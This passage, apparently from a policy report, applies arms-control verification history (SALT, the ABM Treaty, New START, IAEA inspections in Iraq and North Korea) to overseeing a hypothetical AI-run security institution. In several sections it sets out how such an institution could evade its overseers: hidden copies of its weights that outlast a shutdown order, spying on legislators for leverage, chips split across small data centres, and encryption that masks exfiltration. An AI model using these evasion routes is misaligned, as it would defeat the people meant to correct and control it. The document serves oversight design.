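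A functional difference is better evidence than a marking. An aircraft without a bomb bay can't drop bombs from one, whatever its owner intends. Strakelets only marked the B-52s that had been converted to carry cruise missiles, so someone could have secretly converted a B-52 and left them off.

SALT II had a rule for pilotless aircraft that would suit an institution with drones. Once either side had tested or deployed one vehicle of a type to deliver weapons, every vehicle of that type counted as a weapon carrier. Unarmed pilotless aircraft were exempt from the cruise missile rules only if they looked different from cruise missiles, and neither side could convert them into long-range cruise missiles.

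### What makes a limit observable

The SALT experience suggests five properties that make a limit easier to check from outside. The most basic is that breaking the limit leaves a physical trace. Outsiders can see a new silo, but many of a weapon's qualities are hidden from them. According to the foreword to Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles, outsiders could not reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead type from its appearance, its test flights or what carried it.

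The trace should also be hard to hide or move. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book on verification from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, contrasts photographs with telemetry. Hiding a large weapon from a satellite takes elaborate and often unreliable camouflage, but a country can make its telemetry unreadable just by encrypting it.

Both sides need to agree where the threshold lies. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to enlarge missile silos "significantly". NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)* records that this meant by more than 10–15% of their dimensions. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15% deeper adds 15% to its volume, making it 15% wider adds 32% (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and doing both adds 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The two sides could argue about which of these the wording allowed. SALT II instead limited the increase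 in volume to 32%, whether the builder made the silo deeper, wider or both.

A trace also has to last or recur long enough for somebody to see it. Silos stay in place for years. A missile test is over quickly, but Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that a new weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, which gave the other side many chances to watch.

Finally, the trace should have few innocent causes. In 1973, the United States saw about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. They had blow-away doors and the kind of suspension that launchers use, but the Soviet Union said they were launch control centres. The United States accepted this explanation in 1977, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a Heritage Foundation paper that is critical of Soviet conduct.

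Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that an agreement needs more monitoring when a technology's military uses are harder to tell from its civilian ones. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A trace is weak evidence of a breach if institutions that follow the rules often leave it too.

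### Five limits on an AI institution

No one has tested limits like these on an AI security institution, so the ratings below are only rough judgements.

| Limit | Physical trace? | Hard to hide or move? | Clear threshold? | Lasts long enough? | Few innocent causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No armed machines outside a declared zone | Yes | Large ones only | If "armed" goes by type | Sometimes | Partly |
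| No facility beyond a declared list | Yes | Mostly | If "facility" goes by size | Yes | Partly |
| No use of force without a human countersignature | Of the force, not the signature | Partly | Yes | Usually | Partly |
| No spying on legislators | Rarely | No | Partly | Rarely | No |
| No copying of itself elsewhere | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes, but out of sight | No |

Outsiders could see large machines in the open and tell whether they had left the zone, especially if its boundary followed a coast or a fence. They would probably miss small drones in a lorry, and might not be able to tell whether a drone they saw was armed. A rule like SALT II's would help them judge this by treating every machine as armed if the institution had ever tested or used one of that type with a weapon. The institution then couldn't use the same model for rescue work outside the zone, unless the rescue version had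 a functional difference, such as no mounting points for weapons.

A list of facilities is probably the easiest of the five limits to check, because buildings are hard to move and a single undeclared one would prove a breach. But a warehouse looks much the same whether it holds drones or furniture, and the institution might rent rooms in someone else's building. The founders could reduce arguments over what counts as a facility if they defined it by floor area or computing capacity rather than purpose, but the institution could then spread its work over many sites just below the threshold.

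Outsiders could often see that the institution had used force, but not whether a person had countersigned the decision. If the countersignature rule required each signature to reach the overseers before the institution acted, the overseers could match signatures to incidents, and a strike without a signature would be a breach. They still wouldn't know whether the person who signed had understood the decision or had relied on a misleading briefing from the institution. They might also never learn of some uses of force, such as a secret detention.

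Spying on legislators is much harder to observe. Copying a message leaves the original unchanged, so the legislators may never notice. A technician might find spyware on a legislator's phone, but a foreign government could have put it there. The founders could instead ban the institution from keeping any equipment in the legislature's buildings or networks. Outsiders could check that rule more easily, but it wouldn't stop the institution from intercepting the same messages elsewhere.

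Outsiders also couldn't see an extra copy of the institution's AI on a disk, and sending it there might look like any other encrypted traffic. Running the copy would take chips and electricity, which leave traces, but ordinary computing leaves them too. In MacAskill's design, the institution already stores its weights in several places, so the overseers would have to find an unauthorized copy in addition to the authorized ones. They could limit the number and capacity of the data cables leaving the buildings that hold the weights, which would make a large transfer slower and easier to notice, but someone could still carry a copy out on a disk.

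The limits on spying and copying may matter more than the other three. An institution that spied on legislators could gain leverage over the people who oversee it, and a hidden copy could keep running after the institution was ordered to shut down. The founders would leave out both limits if they chose only those that are easy to check.

### Keeping the limit but defeating its purpose

In *Breakout*, a 1970s draft report for the US arms control agency, Harris warned that SALT negotiators were drawn to limits they could verify, even where other things mattered more to the strategic balance. The limits they chose were proxies, and a party can comply with a proxy while defeating its purpose.

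The limit on silo size is an example. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with much heavier ones. The two sides never agreed in SALT I on what counted as heavy, so the United States relied partly on limiting the size of the silos. The Soviet Union then replaced the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100. US intelligence didn't find that the silos had grown by more than the agreement allowed, and the State Department concluded that there had been no violation. The Senate committee wrote that the SS-19 had "circumvented the safeguards" that the United States thought it had obtained.

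The freeze on launchers had a similar weakness, since either side could put more warheads on each missile. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* concludes that the growth in warheads seriously reduced the value of both agreements. None of this required cheating, and SIPRI notes that US contract law lets a party go right up to the limits of an agreement, while the Soviet Union treated anything a treaty did not forbid as permitted.

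An AI security institution could similarly keep its armed machines inside the zone but give them longer-range weapons, or have one person countersign a thousand strikes at once. The overseers might confirm every day that it was within its limits, even though those limits no longer protected what they were meant to protect.

### Ways to strengthen a proxy

One remedy is to pair limits, so that getting round one means breaking another. SALT II limited launchers, MIRV launchers, the number of warheads on each type of missile, the weight of missiles and how much silos could be enlarged. An institution's founders could combine the zone with a limit on the range of its weapons. But they would have to foresee the ways round each limit. In SALT I, US negotiators let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines partly because Soviet submarines were at a geographical disadvantage. The Soviet SS-N-8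 missile then turned out to have a longer range than the negotiators expected. Extra limits also tend to concern qualities such as range, which are harder to check.

Founders could also ban the steps that lead to a forbidden capability. SALT II banned flight tests of existing types of missile with more warheads than before. A country could rehearse releasing extra warheads without loading them on the missile, so the treaty counted each release manoeuvre even if the missile released nothing. This worked less well for reloading silos. SALT II banned rapid reload systems, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* describes a Soviet exercise in reloading SS-18 silos that most US analysts thought violated the treaty's intent, though it did not clearly break its terms.

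Bans on early steps may also come too late. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, rejects as a myth the common belief that a ban on MIRVs would have been verifiable only before the United States finished its flight tests. An AI institution could probably develop some new capabilities in simulation, without physical tests that outsiders could observe.

A third remedy is to ban concealment. Overseers who can't see what is under a roof may still see the roof, and if the rules forbid it, building it is a breach. SALT II banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, including the encryption of telemetry. Such bans can have some effect. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union stopped expanding its concealment after the United States objected in the joint commission that dealt with disputes.

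But SALT II allowed encryption that did not impede verification, and SIPRI describes the test for telling permitted from prohibited encryption as poorly defined. A party could not easily show that a message it could not decode contained something it was entitled to know. A security institution would have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as patrol routes and informants' names. If its rules let it encrypt those, outsiders might not be able to tell a message about tomorrow's patrols from one carrying part of a copy of its weights.

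## What can be seen without the institution's cooperation?

In SALT, each side relied on remote sensors that the treaties call national technical means. These are a state's own satellites, radars and other instruments, used to check another party without entering its territory. They provide nearly independent observation, because the watched party doesn't own the instruments, hold the records or interpret them. But that party still controls what there is to see, and for some sensors it also controls the signal.

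### From Geneva to SALT

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Soviet and Western blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They designed a network of about 180 stations, many on Soviet or American soil, that would record seismic waves, sound and radio signals, and collect radioactive debris. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) describes another Geneva conference late that year, on military forces in Europe, where delegates first explored what satellites could observe with cameras and radar.

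From 1946 to 1970, the United States insisted on some form of inspection on the ground, and the Soviet Union usually replied that inspection was an excuse for spying. Satellites made it possible to inspect without Soviet consent, and the United States flew its first successful photographic mission in August 1960. *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977) reports that the early cameras could, at best, distinguish objects about eight metres across. Even so, two missions were enough to refute Soviet claims of superiority in missiles. By 1977, satellite images could show whether a car had a number plate but were not quite sharp enough to read it.

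The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal, then dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation. SIPRI thinks this was most likely because Soviet leaders saw how useful their own satellites would be. The United States made acceptance easier by keeping quiet, and no president admitted until 1978 that American satellites were photographing Soviet territory.

The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* says that US intelligence reported in 1968 that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. Analysts were sure that the satellites would have photographed any that existed. This inference is sound only if the coverage is thorough. In 1972, the two countries signed SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and relied on national technical means to verify both.

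Officers at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, were less confident and complained of "patent optimism" in the negotiators' studies. The NRO calculated that it might have to raise launches of its main search satellite from four a year to six, partly to photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile anti-missile weapons. Even then, a mobile launcher could have moved many times between photographs.

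### What each sensor shows and misses

| Sensor | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, silos, ships, vehicles and construction | Anything under a roof or cloud, or that moves between passes |
| Infrared sensors | Heat from rocket engines, power plants and working machinery | What the machinery is doing, and faint or well-hidden heat |
| Radar | Shapes on the ground through cloud and darkness, and missiles in flight | The contents of a building or a missile |
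| Telemetry receivers | How a missile performs in a test flight | Data that the tester encrypts or never transmits |
| Seismometers | The place and rough size of an underground explosion | Small or muffled explosions, and whether an explosion was nuclear |
| Radionuclide detectors | Radioactive particles and gases from a nuclear explosion | Tests that leak very little, and often the exact place |

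Different sensors used together can show much more than any one of them alone. A seismometer can locate an explosion, and a trace of radioactive xenon can show that it was probably nuclear, although reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon.

Accurate measurements can still mislead. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and seismologists estimated each test's size from the strength of its seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits those waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so a formula based on American tests could overstate the size of a Soviet test by a factor of two or more. Each side accused the other of exceeding the limit. According to SIPRI, these alleged violations may well never have happened.

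Identifying what an object is for can be harder than finding it. In 1969, American officials considered a ban on testing MIRVs. Observers could have watched for vehicles that released several objects in space, but American spy satellites did this too, because they sent their film home in capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO compared the capsules with warheads by weight, drag, propulsion and the time and place of release. The Space Review quotes his conclusion that none of these characteristics was distinctive enough to define a verifiable ban.

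The Soviet SA-5 missile caused a longer argument. American satellites had found its launch sites, and intelligence analysts concluded by the late 1960s that the missile was meant to shoot down aircraft. Others in the US military thought the Soviet Union could upgrade it to intercept ballistic missiles. The dispute mostly ended in 1970, when a Soviet official at the talks confirmed the CIA's view that an upgrade would require replacing nearly every component. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, it announced that it would judge such missiles by their tests, for example by treating an air-defence missile as an anti-missile weapon if the Soviet Union tested it at altitudes no aircraft could reach.

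Sensors also miss much of what happens before a weapon appears. Perry estimated that an intercontinental missile took four to eight years to develop and deploy. Satellites could not observe many of the early stages, such as preparing a factory or training crews, and he thought only intercepted communications, defectors or spies were likely to reveal them.

### Two bans that protect the sensors

In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by those means. SALT I repeats both promises. The ban on concealment exempts existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so.

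Neither treaty defines national technical means. The United States didn't want to reveal its secret systems, and feared that any system missing from a list would be unprotected. The Soviet Union reportedly didn't want to legitimise American listening posts in third countries. The vague wording left room for new technology, but according to SIPRI the Soviet Union never accepted those listening posts as legitimate, and so considered itself free to interfere with them. It also held that a satellite could lawfully verify a treaty but not gather other military intelligence, although the same photograph can be used for both.

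The ban on interference can also provide a warning. Perry argued that if one side openly blinded the other's satellites, this would be a clear sign that arms control had failed. But if a satellite seemed to fail naturally, its owner might not know how to respond. The United States had few replacements ready in 1977, so a well-timed failure could have given the other side time to deploy weapons unseen.

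Both superpowers had reasons to keep these promises beyond having made them. Each relied on its own satellites, and the United States had begun developing anti-satellite weapons partly so that it could threaten to respond in kind if its satellites were attacked. The overseers of an AI security institution might be unable to make such a threat. If the institution also ran the air defences or the satellite network, it could block their surveillance more easily than they could respond.

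### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

Perry wrote that, apart from imagery, American national technical means ultimately depended on Soviet cooperation. This is true of telemetry, which the sender can encrypt, but overstated for seismometers and radars, which don't need the other side to transmit anything.

According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union began encrypting its missile telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could intercept. When SALT II restricted the practice in 1979, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, promised that his country would not encrypt the information essential to verifying the treaty. But the American press later reported that telemetry from some tests of a new missile was completely encrypted, and in January 1984 President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule.

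When the United States complained in the two countries' joint commission, the Soviet side reportedly asked which data it needed and couldn't get. The United States was reluctant to answer fully because that would have revealed how its analysts used telemetry and where their methods were weak. The Soviet Union also had a legitimate interest in secrecy, because the signals that revealed a missile's payload, which SALT II limited, also helped analysts estimate its accuracy, which the treaty didn't cover.

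A complete ban on encryption would have been simpler, but the United States never proposed one. Its negotiators expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and parts of the American armed forces may have wanted to keep the option. A ban would also have left other ways to hide the data. A country could record it on a tape inside the missile and recover the tape later, or transmit it in a narrow beam that only its own stations could receive.

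The two sides eventually dealt with the problem by cooperating more closely. Scher and colleagues note that under the 1991 START treaty, each gave the other almost all the telemetry from its missile tests, and any equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. The treaty also largely banned encryption, so each side could compare the tapes it received with what its own antennas had picked up. An AI institution's overseers could use the same arrangement for the status signals its machines transmit, but only if the institution agreed to send readable signals or its founders had required it to.

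### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty had to limit radars as well as missiles. Large radars take years to build, so a country that built them early could later assemble a nationwide missile defence much faster. Article VI therefore allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, where they would be less useful for defending the interior. Other countries can check both conditions by satellite. But an agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars for tracking objects in space, and nobody can tell from a photograph what a radar is for.

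In 1983, American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was about 750 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. An early-warning radar there would have broken the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required such radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites.

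The United States replied that the building closely resembled a Soviet early-warning radar at Pechora and pointed in a poor direction for tracking satellites. In January 1984, Reagan reported that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later his administration stated without qualification that it was one. Some American officials suspected that the radar was meant to direct anti-missile weapons, which would have been more serious. Three members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, but the argument about its purpose continued.

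In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his country's legislature that the radar violated the treaty. The government had already agreed to dismantle it. Former Soviet officials later explained that the radar was meant to close a gap in early-warning coverage, and that planners chose the inland site because building there would cost much less than building in the far north.

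Remote sensing worked well here, revealing the radar years before it could operate. Neither side disputed where it stood or which way it faced. The evidence about its purpose also favoured the American view, since a space-tracking radar would probably have looked different and faced elsewhere. Even so, the admission came six years after the photographs, and only after Soviet politics had changed.

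A different rule might have shortened the argument, but better cameras probably would not have helped much. If the treaty had banned every inland radar above a certain power, the photographs would have come close to proving a violation, but the ban would also have covered some legitimate space-tracking radars. The founders of an AI institution would face the same choice whenever they considered exempting a building or machine because of its purpose, such as an armed drone kept outside the permitted zone "for maintenance".

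### What was lost with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data, and had barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States then stopped sending its own.

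The treaty's last three years therefore show roughly what the United States could verify without inspections. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but concluded in its 2024 report that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, cites this assessment, which was made using national technical means instead of inspections, as evidence that those means can be very capable. NTI's *The End of New START* notes, however, that the United States said in three consecutive annual reports that it could not confirm Russia had kept to the warhead limit. Remote sensing could apparently rule out a large breach but not a small one.

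The uncertainty comes from how many warheads the missiles carry. FAS estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles and 200–300 to its submarine-based missiles. Even a perfect count of the missiles would therefore leave 600–700 warheads in doubt, or about 40–45% of the old limit of 1,550. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because loading hundreds of warheads takes time and some of the work might be visible.

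*Nukes Without Limits?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed four specialists about what comes after New START. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the treaty negotiations, expects the range of intelligence estimates of Russian forces to widen, leading commanders to ask for more weapons. The article also warns that, without the promise not to interfere, analysts could mistake a disturbance to an early-warning satellite for the start of an attack.

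Since inspectors are unlikely to return soon, a researcher at FAS has co-written a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", in which states would agree to let each other count launchers and track bombers with national or commercial satellites. This could replace much of the old system, but not the warhead counts.

### Finding data centres

An AI security institution would need large numbers of computer chips, which need electricity and cooling. The most relevant recent evidence therefore comes from attempts to find AI data centres from outside. Epoch AI, a research group, looks for three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It then estimates a site's power from the number and size of the cooling units, as described in its *Methodology*. About 80% of these estimates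 should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. That is a large share for a group without spies or secret satellites, but the database also relies on building permits, news reports and company statements, which nobody would provide for a secret site. Some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, and it is often unclear which company is using a building's chips.

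Suppose overseers start with a 10% chance that an institution has a hidden data centre, and their search has a 46% chance of finding one if it exists and never raises false alarms. If they find nothing, the chance that there is a hidden data centre falls to 5.7%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because a deliberately hidden data centre is harder to find than an average one.

Images are better for checking claims about a site the overseers already know about. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares photographs of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. In April 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August, although the company may have meant something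 different by its announcement.

The same study describes xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15 gas turbines. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. The case is close to ideal for an outside check because the limit was a number and the turbines were visible from above.

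Small sites are much harder to find. The usual unit of size is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The powers below assume about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, based on the figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips in Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*:

| H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
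| 100,000 | 120 MW | Easy |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | Probably fairly easy |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | A state could probably hide it |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 0.12 MW | Probably quite difficult |

The rating for 5,000 chips is Scher and Thiergart's, and the others are from Scher and colleagues. All are informed judgements, not test results. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly estimated that satellites may become unreliable below about 10 megawatts. They compared controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones as parts of enforcing an AI agreement, and concluded that finding hidden ones would fail first as violations came to need less computing.

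An institution could exploit this by dividing its chips among many buildings, for example by putting 100,000 chips in twenty sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart expect AI developers to be able to train a model across such sites at an acceptable extra cost. They also report that chips' performance per watt has been improving by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 1 megawatt in five years (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly because such chips would make data centres easier to hide.

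Data centres are easier to detect during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites could probably track the building of an underwater data centre, especially if overseers also watched the ships that lay power cables and the few factories that make the pressure vessels. Finding a finished one would be much harder, although maintenance visits might reveal it. Overseers would therefore do better to start watching before an institution is built.

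### Movement, heat and software

Overseers could also watch an institution's machines by satellite. Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. One company, Vantor, can return to a high-priority place 15 times a day and make out objects the size of a cutting board. If those visits were evenly spaced, they would be 96 minutes apart, so a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h could leave its zone just after one visit, go 48 km and return before the next. Clouds and darkness would lengthen the gaps for ordinary cameras.

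Satellites could miss a brief patrol, but they would probably show a new depot or the ruins of a building. Infrared images might show that a supposedly empty building was full of working machines. Baker and colleagues expect such images to be most useful alongside inspections of suspicious sites, since a hot roof could have many causes.

None of this reveals much about software. A data centre that uses 50 megawatts could be used to plan patrols, read legislators' messages or train a successor to the institution's AI, and all three could look the same from above. Outsiders could notice a jump in power use and ask for an explanation, but they would have to rely on the institution's answer. A hidden copy of the AI might be even harder to notice, because running a model generally takes much less computing than training it.

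SIPRI argued that the more an arms control violation mattered militarily, the harder it would be to keep secret. With thousands of nuclear weapons on each side, a country would have had to hide a great many more to gain much, which would have taken years and involved many people. This advantage may not carry over to an AI institution, where a serious violation could be small. One unauthorized copy of an AI on a modest number of chips might matter more than a hundred extra drones, and setting it up might not involve any people.

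The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows the ABM Treaty's language almost word for word. Its parties would use national technical means to check one another, and would not interfere with those means or deliberately conceal anything from them. Scher and colleagues accept that this would not detect every dangerous violation, so they add protection for whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites.

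## What makes an inspector's access independent?

Inspectors can look inside buildings that satellites can't see into. But the party they are inspecting may still decide which buildings they enter, when they come and whom they meet. If it decides all of this, inspectors may learn little more from a visit than from its own written report, as the IAEA found in Iraq.

### Iraq and the buildings next door

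Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for about a decade, even though it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear sites Iraq declared. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that these inspections had been regular and had not indicated any significant diversion of nuclear material (Hansard, 1991).

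Much of the programme was at a site the inspectors already knew, the Tuwaitha research centre. They had been visiting two reactors, a small store and a small fuel laboratory at the site. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, as saying that Tuwaitha turned out to have "a whole, new area" they had never entered. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there.

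The inspectors may well have correctly measured everything Iraq showed them, but their findings were weak evidence because Iraq would have passed the same inspections with or without a secret programme in other buildings. Jacques Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks the underlying mistake was a belief, shared by governments and the IAEA, that countries which had signed the NPT would keep to it (*Timeline Iraq*, 2004). Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) puts more of the blame on habit inside the agency, where checking declared material had become routine.

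After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors unconditional access to people, documents and technology in Iraq. Iraq still hid what it could, for example by cleaning up the buildings where it had enriched uranium. Unannounced visits and swipe samples made hiding harder. To take a swipe sample, inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. By the summer of 1991, Iraq had admitted to parts of its nuclear programme. From August 1994, the IAEA kept inspectors in Baghdad permanently, and they could go anywhere at any time.

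The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. Satellite images helped them prepare for later visits but could not show whether Iraq was doing nuclear work, and Baute recalls that people accepted the most pessimistic guesses without question. A country that keeps its promises is therefore worse off when inspectors leave, because it can no longer show that it is complying.

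The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American-led forces invaded later that month, and their search for weapons found nothing to contradict him. Baute was defending his office's record, but the American-led searchers had no reason to support it.

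Few hosts will accept such powers. Iraq did so after losing a war, and *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the UN body that looked for Iraq's other banned weapons, says the right to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for later inspections. The founders of an AI security institution, however, could include this right in its rules before the institution was able to refuse, though they would still need some way to enforce it later.

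### North Korea and the samples that didn't match

North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992, almost five years late. In May, North Korea declared its nuclear material, including less than 100 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

The IAEA took samples in North Korea and analysed them itself. Americium builds up in plutonium after separation, so a laboratory can estimate when the plutonium was separated. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), part of a history that the agency published, recounts that the analysis showed several separation operations instead of the one North Korea had declared. The waste that North Korea handed over did not match the plutonium either. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it declared, but the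 samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

The inspectors were on declared sites, as they had been in Iraq. North Korea had written the declaration and chosen what to show, but it did not control what the samples contained or who analysed them. It probably also underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from so little material. An institution run by capable AI would be less likely to make that mistake.

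The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures of a type usually used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. Samples of any waste inside might have shown how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. According to an IAEA account of talks in late 1992, agency officials had already seen one of the buildings that September and wanted to return to take samples. The North Koreans answered that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit. They later refused all access, saying the buildings were military.

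The IAEA already had the right to demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, and in February 1993 its board backed such a demand to North Korea. North Korea responded by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. The board reported the country to the Security Council, which voted in May to "invite" it to meet its obligations.

In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, steps towards diplomatic relations and two new reactors worth about $4 billion. The inspectors would have to wait at least five years for access to the two buildings. Critics said the deal would encourage other countries to do the same. Fischer thought the deal was worth making if it ended the weapons programme. The programme continued, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

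### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which countries can accept on top of their standard inspection agreements. A country that does so must declare much more, including factories that make centrifuge parts, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the use of each building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit certain other places to resolve a question, and take environmental samples there.

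With these powers, inspectors could have entered the new area at Tuwaitha. Baute argues that Iraq could not then have done most of its secret work there. In a training series by PNNL, a US government laboratory, a former IAEA official similarly says that reform made sense only if it addressed undeclared work at places the agency already knew about.

Inspectors already had a legal right to the special inspection that North Korea refused, so one of the Protocol's most useful effects may be to make unusual visits routine. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that investigating a suspicious site is politically much easier in countries with a Protocol. If inspectors regularly ask to see extra buildings, they can do so without implying an accusation, and a refusal is more noticeable.

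The same report finds no known major failure of the IAEA's checks in countries with a Protocol. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the checks work, because there have been at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody knows how many others went undetected. The Protocol is also voluntary, so a country with something to hide can decline it or stop applying it. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

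### Who controls the visit

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have given inspectors very different kinds of access. New START let each side inspect the other's declared bases up to 18 times a year. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watch its gate day and night. The factory had produced the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still produced the SS-25, which was legal and had a similar first stage. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. The monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START until December 2009, and New START replaced it with a requirement that Russia give notice before a missile left the factory.

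| | Additional Protocol | New START | Votkinsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors could go | Any building on a declared nuclear site, and some other places | Declared bases of their choice | One factory's gate |
| Notice | 24 hours, or 2 during another inspection | 32 hours before arrival in the country, with the base named after they landed | None |
| Main methods | Measurements and samples | Counting the warheads on a missile they chose | Measuring and X-raying large loads |
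| Main gap | Places with no known link to nuclear work | The time between visits | Missiles made somewhere else |

To enforce a limit on an institution's armed drones, overseers could combine the two designs. Inspectors at the factory gate would count every new drone, so the institution could not deceive them by moving drones around before a visit. Inspectors who were free to choose which depots to visit could look for drones that had never passed through the gate.

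Inspectors need both free choice of site and short notice, because a host that knows where they are going or has a week to clean up may be able to hide the evidence. How short the notice must be depends on how quickly the evidence can disappear. Removing a hall full of centrifuges takes days and may leave uranium particles behind. An AI institution could delete a file or move a copy of itself in seconds, so even the Protocol's two hours' notice would be far too long. The inspectors would need to have access to the system already, or have records that the institution couldn't reach.

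Independence also depends on who carries the tools and samples. If the host supplies the measuring equipment or sends the samples to its own laboratory, it controls a step between the event and the finding. North Korea's reluctance to allow sampling at the two suspected waste stores suggests it had come to see sampling as a greater threat than a visit.

Hosts can also control whom inspectors talk to. The inspectors in Iraq had the right to interview anyone, but until 1995 Iraq usually offered them a single "spokesperson" for each technical area. Then Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled the country. Iraq expected him to reveal what he knew, so it handed over large quantities of documents and let inspectors meet the relevant staff. An AI institution might have very few human staff to interview, and questioning one of its AI systems would only produce another report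 from the institution itself. Former employees and outside contractors could be more useful.

The auditors in Gujarat and the inspectors on Soviet whaling ships got their income from people who wanted clean results. IAEA inspectors are more independent because all the agency's member states fund it. But a country can reject individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. If an AI institution is allowed to object to an inspector, someone else should decide whether the objection is reasonable.

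None of these conditions matters if the host can keep the inspectors out at little cost to itself.

### Iran's refusal since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed by its parliament, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that escaped the bombing. But Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since the attacks.

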